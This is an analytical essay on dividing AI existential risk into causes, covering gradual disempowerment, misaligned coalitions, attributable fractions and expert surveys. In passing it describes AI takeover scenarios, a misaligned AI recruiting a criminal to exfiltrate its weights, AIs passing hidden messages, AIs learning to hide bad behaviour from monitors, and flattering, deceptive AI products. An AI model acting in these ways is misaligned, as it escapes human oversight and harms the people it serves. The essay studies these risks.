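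Their deepest disagreement is about the state. Davidson finds it hard to see how a few dozen people at the top of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies could all lose power. They would have honest superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit does not believe a few dozen people control these organisations even now. He thinks a head of government or chief executive often serves the institution more than they direct it, and he expects institutions to align their AI to themselves. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the money is spent.

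Duvenaud also uses the monarchy as an example, but one reader of the exchange pointed out that it lost power partly through force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings, warned by the fate of Louis XVI of France, gave up most of the power that was left. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the others. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but it is weak evidence that this happens without violence.

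Davidson also asked why leaders who saw the danger would not just change the AI's goals. The co-author suggested that some would knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI does as it pleases afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest, because leaders must keep power in the short run to have any in the long run. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains. This account is plausible, but neither Davidson nor the co-author had a way to measure how strong the pressure would be.

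Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that is misaligned but does not seek power. Customers like being flattered, so truthful AI gradually disappears from the market. People adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a tiny amount of value and diverts over 99% to its own ends. He found this scenario coherent, and a version in which alignment is fully solved "more convincing than I expected". In that version, companies know how to make AI truthful but choose not to, and in time deceive themselves about it.

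He still did not think the danger was large. AI has to be accurate where customers can check it, and that accuracy might generalise. He also doubted that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If millions of AI researchers worked on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed, they would probably either fix the problem or be so misaligned that the real threat would be an ordinary takeover. Because the process is slow, people could also respond to it as it happened.

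### If every AI served its own user

In a separate discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the stronger claim that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem if developers solved "single-single" alignment, in which each AI faithfully serves one person. He argued that people could ask their AIs what a proposed form of government would lead to, and reject it if the AIs predicted that humans would lose all power. Shareholders and board members could also have AI representatives, and would vote against changes that would disempower them. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, they would probably take only part of the world's resources with them.

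Greenblatt's argument holds even if people are selfish and don't cooperate, as long as some powerful people want to keep their power and have honest advice about how to do so. He accepts that other people could lose their power, and that human power grabs are a serious concern.

Kulveit doubted the starting point, because he did not think anyone was seriously trying to align AI to individuals. He imagined an AI that politely confirms its user is being disempowered and says that only a massive reform of government would help, then explains that it cannot legally assist with that and offers mental health advice instead. According to the paper, even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily be enough, so its case does not depend on Kulveit's doubt.

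A defender of the paper used a simple model to explain why. Two teams of humans and AI, A and B, compete for a week, and the more powerful team survives. The people in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while the people in B add the condition that they stay in charge. The defender predicts that A survives but its humans lose control, even though every AI in the model has followed its instructions.

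Greenblatt objected that the people in A must not care about keeping control. He identified a deeper disagreement about cost. His opponents seemed to think that keeping AI aligned carries a permanent penalty, while he thought that paying once could be enough. The difference is large over time. If staying in charge costs team B a tenth of its power once, and the teams then grow at the same rate, B will always have 90% as much power as A. If it costs B 1% of its relative power every year, B will have about 37% as much as A after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. (These rates are only illustrative.)

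This makes Greenblatt's conclusion more plausible for the first decades after powerful AI than for the very long run. Even if the penalty never went away on its own, people could remove it by agreeing to stop competing, and his conclusion could still hold if they did so in time. If at least one major power refused, his conclusion would be doubtful.

### Accumulated damage and resistance

Catastrophe can build up gradually in ways other than a slow loss of control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller AI harms weaken society over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Toby Ord has described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so an estimate that strictly followed his wording might leave out the slow build-up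 altogether.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2035. Fake videos have become nearly impossible to detect, governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI-designed financial products have made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down the markets. People no longer trust their governments or the news, which makes it hard to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

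This scenario leaves the world in ruins, whereas in gradual disempowerment Duvenaud's apartment dwellers live in a booming economy that no longer needs them. It doesn't require superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still take it seriously. But it includes a cyberattack, and perhaps acts of war, which a forecaster may already have counted as misuse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread around the world quickly, but not that it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative catastrophe less likely than the decisive kind. She may be right,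 but she gives no probability for either, and the lack of a reason to rank the two risks is not evidence that they are equal. As a next step, she proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that hardly resist. He argues that every feedback loop in their scenarios makes things worse. Real societies also have loops that slow change, as when workers who lose their jobs organise against the technology that replaced them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, went on strike partly to demand protection from AI.

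Jedlička expects countries to diverge as well. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. A global, permanent loss of control would have to overcome all of these systems. He also thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before such AI exists.

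The criticism is fair of accounts in which loss of control meets little resistance, but other accounts partly answer it. Duvenaud expects mass protest and thinks it will give governments a reason to take away people's freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička acknowledges, assume that AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution. The historical examples are also less encouraging than they look, because the machine-breakers had little lasting success and strikes lose their force once machines do the work. Organised resistance will therefore be strongest early on, when most people still have little reason to join it.

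Divergence between countries may not prevent disempowerment if the countries that hand over control fastest also become the most powerful. Resistance could also stop a quiet decline but cause a civil war or a war between states. Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years or decades before unrest broke out. During that time, it would be hard to tell whether his account or the gradual one was right.

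## Replacing the categories

Each borderline case so far has needed a special rule to classify it, and a few writers conclude that nobody should divide the risk this way. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace 2020), a short post for the research group AI Impacts, argues that a bad outcome often reflects the values of several parties at once, so it may make little sense to ask whether people or AI wanted it.

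Grace imagines a man called Bob who is deciding whether to get an AI that plans business strategy. His company will thrive with it and struggle without it. The AI's real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and systems like it slowly accumulate resources and influence. Bob suspects that if this goes on, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably gets one anyway, just as companies use petrol vehicles even when their leaders expect climate change to be a catastrophe one day. In Grace's scenario, the systems eventually put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

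This looks like misalignment, because the AI's strange values won. Grace thinks it also sounds like misuse, because Bob knew what would happen and preferred it to a glorious human future in which his business did worse. It may even have been an accident by the legislators or developers who left the decision to Bob. On Grace's account, this future required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment. Bob and the AI both gained, and the losses were in distant and future resources that Bob didn't own or care about.

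Calling Bob a misuser is the weakest part of this. Misuse usually means deliberate harm, and Bob foresees and accepts the catastrophe but doesn't aim for it, so by that definition he is only reckless, like the developers Krueger describes. Calling him reckless still doesn't settle which category the case belongs in, because the outcome depended both on choices like his and on the AI's goals.

Grace says this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future and not a weird corner case. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that by 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, offers some indirect support. The team tried to code each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it. For 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between the two. That figure counts written descriptions, some of them merely vague,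 so a forecaster can't use it to estimate what share of the probability comes from mixed causes.

### Ngo's misaligned coalition

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo drew on research he had done at OpenAI to propose dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something on its own. After that first instruction, events may look much as they would if the AI had started them itself.

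Ngo proposes replacing the categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs that attempts to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He thinks people working on prevention usually don't need to find out.

His technical reason is that the two problems call for much of the same work. A company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour can use a lot of the same infrastructure to monitor its users. Looking for an AI that will one day stop behaving well is similar to looking for a planted backdoor, since in both cases some rare input makes the system act completely differently. AIs that pass each other hidden messages pose a problem similar to jailbreaking, in which a user finds words that make a model misbehave, except that the words come from another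 AI.

On governance, Ngo argues that the size of the actor matters more than whether it is human. Military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people usually discuss bioweapons as something terrorists might build with openly released AI. The terrorist threat is a reason to restrict access. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it, so someone who worries mainly about states might want more open release, to help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military has deployed widely.

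Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy and, unlike Ngo, keep misuse and misalignment separate. Their plan partly supports Ngo, since it uses monitoring and access controls against both. But limiting a dangerous model to vetted users doesn't address the risk that the model has aims of its own. They also suggest that developers may want to avoid training an AI on its monitor's outputs, because it could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Engineers who thought only about malicious users could easily miss this risk.

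Ignoring who leads the coalition also means ignoring whether the leader can be persuaded to stop. A human leader might fear prison, accept a deal, or listen to a warning that the AI will turn on its allies. If an AI leads, threats, deals and warnings may still work on its human helpers, who might not know they are working for an AI. How much that helps depends on how many humans the coalition needs. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to replace the human supporters that a coup now requires. If it does, the leader of a human-led coalition might be the only person in it left to persuade.

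Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two more reasons to care who leads. They think society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on people's motives, who has access and who is watching. An AI that wants to disempower humanity and is strong enough to do it is by assumption beyond such constraints. They also point out that if AI systems tend to preserve their own goals, takeover would be more dangerous, but some forms of misuse could be harder because a thief might not be able to retrain a stolen system.

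The category of misaligned coalitions lets forecasters count a coup only once when it leaves a human figurehead in front of a misaligned AI, without deciding whether it was a human or an AI takeover. But the definition leaves out Bob, who is not trying to grab power and does nothing illegitimate. Forecasters who used it to estimate the total risk would have to add the slow, legal loss of control separately.

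### When a catastrophe needs several causes

Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar problem, because diseases rarely have a single cause. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease. Each condition is a *component cause*, and blocking any one of them prevents that set from producing the disease. The components need not act at the same time. A head injury that damages someone's balance can contribute to a fall on an icy path years later. Similarly, a decision that a company rushed during an AI race could contribute to an AI takeover long after the race ended.

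In an invented example of 100 catastrophes, a misaligned system does the damage in 60, but only because a reckless race led its developers to release it. Another 20 require misalignment but no race, and the last 20 require only people with hostile intent.

| What the catastrophe needs | Number | Prevented without misalignment | Prevented without the race | Prevented without hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
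| Misalignment and a race | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Misalignment alone | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile intent alone | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The preventable shares are 80%, 60% and 20%. They sum to 160% because the 60 joint cases count under both misalignment and racing. This differs from the problem of competing causes, which is about which danger causes a catastrophe first.

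These shares correspond to what epidemiologists call the *attributable fraction*. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as

(P(D) − P(D | Ē)) / P(D)

where P(D) is the probability of disease in the whole population and P(D | Ē) is the probability among people who were not exposed to the risk factor. If the 100 catastrophes came from 1,000 equally likely futures, the total risk would be 10%. Without misalignment it would be 2%, and (10% − 2%) / 10% is 80%. Epidemiologists can at least observe people who were not exposed. A forecaster has to imagine the same futures with the misalignment taken out.

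Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical cancer rates to show how the double counting arises. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year, compared with 3 among people who only drink and 4 among people who only smoke. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%, and drinking for 8 of the 12, or 67%. They write that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit".

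People have drawn wrong conclusions from shares like these. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes accounted for too much of the total to leave 40%. As Rothman and Greenland explain, this reply assumes that every case has just one cause. Someone who hears that misalignment accounts for 80% of AI risk and concludes that racing can account for at most 20% is making the same mistake, since racing accounts for 60% in the invented example.

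The cause people identify also depends on what they take for granted. Some chickens develop yellow shanks, but only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one and call it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn, will attribute the difference to diet. In the same way, two forecasters could agree on the probability of every catastrophe and still classify the 60 joint cases differently. One who assumes that companies will always race, and is unsure only whether alignment will work, will call them misalignment. Another, who assumes that alignment will fail and is unsure whether governments can stop the race, will call them structural.

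The number of catastrophes each remedy prevents also depends on which comes first. If researchers solve alignment first, ending the race prevents nothing more in this example. If governments end the race first, solving alignment still prevents 20 catastrophes. Now suppose that alignment work succeeds in half of these futures and efforts to end the race succeed in half, independently. Alone, alignment work would prevent 40 catastrophes and efforts to end the race would prevent 30. Together they would prevent 55, not 70, because both would succeed in 15 of the joint cases, where one success would have been enough.

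### Making the shares add up

One way to bring the total back to 100% is to assign each case a single cause, as the Global Burden of Disease study does with deaths. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) describes what happens when 100 people die with both HIV and tuberculosis. The study records all 100 deaths under HIV, so if research money is divided in proportion to recorded deaths, those deaths would give no reason to look for better antibiotics against tuberculosis.

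Applied to the invented example, the same convention would count the 60 joint cases as misalignment, attributing 80% of the catastrophes to misalignment, 20% to hostile intent and none to racing. A funder who followed these percentages would spend nothing on ending the race, even though ending it could prevent 60 of the 100 catastrophes. Wang also describes a coordination problem. Research on helping people stop smoking would reduce lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease, so the separate funds for these diseases might all pay for it, or each might leave it to the others. The same problem could affect measures against racing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such measures would plausibly reduce both takeover and misuse, so specialists in either might expect the other group to do the work.

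A better method is to report each combination of causes separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) does this for deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. It attributes 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two together and 34.7% to neither. These figures sum to 100%. A successful programme against betel quid would prevent the 18.5% and the 27.1%, or 45.6% of the deaths.

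For the invented example, the equivalent is 60% for misalignment with racing, 20% for misalignment alone and 20% for hostile intent alone. This breakdown is the most informative, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For oesophageal cancer, Lee and Wu started with five risk factors whose separate shares summed to 115.8%, and needed 32 figures to replace those shares. They say their assumptions are difficult to check even for diseases with good records. A forecaster would have to guess all 32 figures, so it is probably worth separating only the two or three largest combinations.

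### Sorting by intent, power or prevention

A forecaster who still wants categories could sort catastrophes by whose intent they fulfilled, by who holds power afterwards, or by which intervention would have prevented them. Bob's AI is a useful test of these rules, and so is the misaligned system Shah and colleagues imagine, which gets a criminal to smuggle its weights out of the company. Suppose the criminal does it for money and the stolen copy later takes over the world.

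| Rule | Bob's business AI | The AI that recruits a criminal | Do the shares sum to 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intent was fulfilled | The AI's and Bob's | The AI's, though the criminal also got paid | Only with a further rule for shared intent |
| Who holds power afterwards | AI systems, after several centuries | The AI | Yes, at a fixed date |
| What would have prevented it | Aligned AI, or limits on every company | Aligned AI, or better security | No, because remedies overlap |

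Sorting by intent is open to Grace's objection, since Bob and the AI both get what they want. The classification also depends on what people knew. If the criminal had realised what the AI was planning and helped anyway, the case would look more like Bob's, although the events would be identical. Bensinger and Byrnes ask only what the developers or operators wanted. This avoids the problem and makes both cases unintended, but it leaves Bob's and the criminal's choices out of the classification.

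Sorting catastrophes by who holds power afterwards seems the best rule for comparing headline probabilities. Both cases end with AI in control, and two forecasters can agree on that without agreeing on anyone's motives. The rule needs a date, because Bob's descendants would probably still be running the company in 2100, and an estimate that stopped then would not count AI as in control. It also needs a category for catastrophes that leave nobody in power, such as a pandemic that kills everyone, and a way to recognise a ruler who is only a figurehead. The rule does not show how to prevent any of these outcomes.

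The third rule is the most useful for deciding what to do, provided that the forecaster names an actual intervention. Levine's example is obesity. Changes in diet and exercise would affect deaths very differently from liposuction, even if both removed the same amount of weight, so "deaths preventable by eliminating obesity" has no definite value. "Catastrophes preventable by ending the race" is vague in the same way. A race between countries could end because they signed a treaty or because one country got so far ahead that the others gave up, and the second outcome might make a power grab easier.

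A category can also be defined too broadly to be useful. Levine notes that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, 100% of cases could be attributed to it. If "racing" is defined to include every commercial incentive, its share of AI risk will also approach 100%, and the figure will be little help in choosing a policy.

Applying the intervention rule to Bob's case requires the same precision about "aligned AI". Bob's refusal to buy would have changed little if other companies kept buying, so the realistic remedies are limits on all companies or a different kind of AI. An AI that faithfully served Bob would not have taken the future for itself. But Bob cares about his business, not distant resources, and an AI that shared his priorities might still have used those resources in ways that everyone else would regret. Whether alignment would have prevented the catastrophe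 therefore depends on whether the AI was aligned to Bob or to people in general.

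## What surveys and public estimates include

Most surveys of experts don't specify a cause of catastrophe, so respondents supply their own. This makes the surveys less useful for finding out how much of the risk experts attribute to each cause, even though everyone answers the same question.

### Which catastrophe happened

One exception is from August 2020, when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these explanations was:

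- One AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learned to seek influence during training, and humans went extinct or permanently lost all influence.
- AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lost some influence.
- AI made a war between humans possible or much worse.
- Somebody misused AI on purpose, outside such a war.
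- Something else happened.

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. (This is more than the sum of the three medians because respondents gave their high answers to different scenarios.)

So misaligned AI made up about half of the risk for a typical respondent. If that person put the total risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20%, their figure for misalignment alone would be

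0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

or 10%.

Halving the total is only a rough guide, though. "Something else" had the highest median, and some of the scenarios respondents had in mind there may also have involved misalignment. On the other hand, the third scenario is close to gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith counts only power-seeking AI, so he would leave much of that scenario out. Respondents also disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Their median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

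Applying the 50% to an average from some other survey is even riskier, because the people who worry most about AI may also worry most about misalignment. In an invented example, half of the experts put the total risk at 5% and attribute a fifth of it to misalignment, while the other half put it at 40% and attribute four-fifths. Multiplying the average total of 22.5% by the average share of 50% gives a misalignment risk of about 11%. The true average is 16.5%, because the first half put misalignment risk at 1% and the second half put it at 32%.

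The answers are also more than six years old, and opinions were already changing in 2020, when 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the first scenario since entering the field.

### One question in several versions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Participants who got an extinction question received one of three versions. In the first, they estimated how likely "future AI advances" are to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious "disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

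The first version covers every cause, including an engineered pandemic that killed everyone and a takeover by misaligned AI. A permanent dictatorship is harder to place, because nearly everyone would have lost their power but the human species would still be in charge. The second version covers only loss of control.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, the median respondent in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 5% to the general question about catastrophe caused by AI advances and 10% to the one about loss of control. A consistent respondent would not give the second question a higher probability, since the general question already covers every catastrophe in it. Different people answered the two questions, so the medians don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But subtracting the second median from the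 first to estimate the risk from misuse would give minus 5%. Perhaps the general question leaves people to think of a way AI could end humanity, while the second gives them one. If so, a narrower question can produce a higher estimate.

The time limit made less difference. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% without a limit and, as Grey and Segerie report, 14.4% for the next 100 years. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the version of the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on a separate question about AI that can outperform humans at all tasks, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts included the extinction questions partly to find out what people had meant by "extremely bad". It ran the survey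 again in 2024, and its October 2025 *FAQ* described those results as "coming soon".

A survey at a Harvard event adapted the general question and added the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The added word may have led people to ignore efforts to slow AI down. It probably explains only part of the difference, because people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

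Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question to 241 language models and also asked for the most likely primary cause. Their median estimate was 10%. The models named loss of control in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. These percentages are shares of answers, not shares of the risk. A respondent who attributed 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of Kauk's other three causes would still name loss of control as the primary cause. The 2020 survey avoided this problem by letting people divide their probability among the scenarios. Kauk also warns that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements, since they are likely to echo published polls and other human writing.

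### Different readings of "disempowerment"

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publication of their results, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

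The question does not mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard and attributed most of their probability to the effects of advancing technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Anyone who quotes the 25% as a P(doom) assumes that AI accounts for nearly all of it, which may be true of this group, though the answers do not show it.

Respondents also had conflicting ideas of disempowerment. One did not count futures in which "reflected human preferences" keep a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another excluded cases where people deliberately empower a successor species, possibly AI, that keeps many of their values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

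If AI systems end up in charge of everything and faithfully carry on human values, the third respondent could count that future as disempowerment, while the first would leave it out. Such choices can change an estimate a great deal. Duvenaud's P(doom) fell from 70–80% to 5–10% when he counted a flourishing future without humans as good.

The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, and the negative score came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032. These scores measure priorities rather than probabilities, but an estimate limited to misalignment would leave out a danger that most respondents want the field to work on more.

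Kulveit objected that the organisers had selected attendees partly because they agreed with one cluster of views, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He added that widely read memos by prominent people had promoted human takeover as a priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Kulveit also found the question about effort confusing, since some people may have assumed a fixed budget while others voted for more of everything. His objection about selection is a good reason not to treat the 25% as the view of experts in general. The possible confusion about effort makes a score as close to zero as −0.14 hard to interpret, but it is a weaker explanation for the +0.78.

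### The same people on narrower and broader outcomes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most direct test of how far scope explains the gap between optimists and pessimists. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, made forecasts and argued with one another over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

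Rosenberg and colleagues asked a group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. By the end of the study, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups used the same definition and deadline, so differences in stated scope cannot explain the gap.

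The definition is much narrower than Bostrom's or Greaves's. Neither a permanent world dictatorship with a functioning economy nor an AI takeover that left most people alive would count. The researchers wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, but they struggled to find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether such a catastrophe had happened. The narrower wording led at least one concerned participant to lower their estimate from 65% to 55%, after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive. Their estimate of AI takeover itself may not have changed.

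The researchers also asked about other bad outcomes, at a participant's suggestion. "Very low well-being" in the table means the median country scores below 4 out of 10 when people rate their own lives.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2100** | | |
| People use AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
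| AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of misalignment, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% |
| **Later periods** | | |
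| Any of these, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of these, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| **Whole period** | | |
| Any of these in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

How much the gap shrinks depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics', a difference of 20 percentage points. For the broader set of outcomes by 2100, the ratio falls to less than 5, but the difference grows to 27 points. Over 1,000 years, the ratio is 1.3 and the difference is 10 points, half the original gap. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore disappears when measured as a ratio, mostly because of the broader outcomes.

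The ratio helps show whether the sceptics consider the danger negligible, and over 1,000 years they clearly don't. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone deciding how much risk to accept this century, and the two groups' estimates for that period are still far apart.

The 40% and 30% are close, but the two groups expect different outcomes. For outcomes by 2100, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the concerned group's medians and less than a hundredth of the sceptics'. More than half of the sceptics' sum comes from a miserable world that people bring about on purpose, such as a global surveillance state. The sceptics consider this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group does. (The medians for separate outcomes need not add up to the median for at least one of them happening.) The concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100, while the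 sceptics give their highest probability to the period after 2200.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summed up the result by saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. This is true, but a reader who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction will think the two sides agree more than they do.

The size of the disagreement also depends on the category. The groups are furthest apart on extinction that AI systems cause intentionally, where their medians differ by a factor of several hundred. For extinction through misuse, the factor is about 18. Estimates limited to misaligned AI therefore show nearly the largest disagreement, while estimates that include every severe harm show much less, even though the groups' views are the same.

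The study had 11 people on each side, recruited because they disagreed, so it cannot show how far apart experts are in general. The changes from one outcome to another are more informative because they come from the same two groups. Some disagreement remained even over 1,000 years. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance that none of the bad outcomes would happen, higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers.

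### Catastrophes short of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, uses lower thresholds. It gives forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

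Superforecasters tend to be sceptical about extinction from AI, but they gave a 70% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Which group is more pessimistic can therefore depend on how much harm the forecast specifies.

A coup that killed few people would not count as a catastrophe in the 10% question, but the institute asked separately about political change. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That estimate includes every route to authoritarian rule, even ones that have little to do with AI.

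MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 AI risks. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of these were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes without action over the next five years. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina would have passed), or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

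With practical precautions, all 24 risks still had a more than 5% chance of catastrophic harm, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

or 71%. The true figure could be much lower, because the risks overlap. A single attack with an AI-designed weapon might count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". These were two of the five risks that stayed above 10% despite precautions. The others were power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. AI systems that pursue unintended goals were not among the five, so somebody who estimated only misalignment would leave out the risks that worried this panel most.

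Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but did not define "catastrophic risks". Despite the paper's title, Field asked experts whether they agreed with statements rather than asking for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

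That need not be a contradiction, because the experts had different risks in mind. One wrote that the main misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms such as growing inequality. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Either could call the risk of AI takeover overstated and still be very worried about AI.

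### Public figures' estimates

P(doom) reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", but gave no number.

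Read literally, Hubinger's estimate has an unusually narrow scope, because it covers only outcomes in which everyone dies within ten years. It leaves out permanent dictatorship and any takeover that people survive. He did not exclude misuse, but he went on to say that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, so he was probably thinking mainly of misaligned AI.

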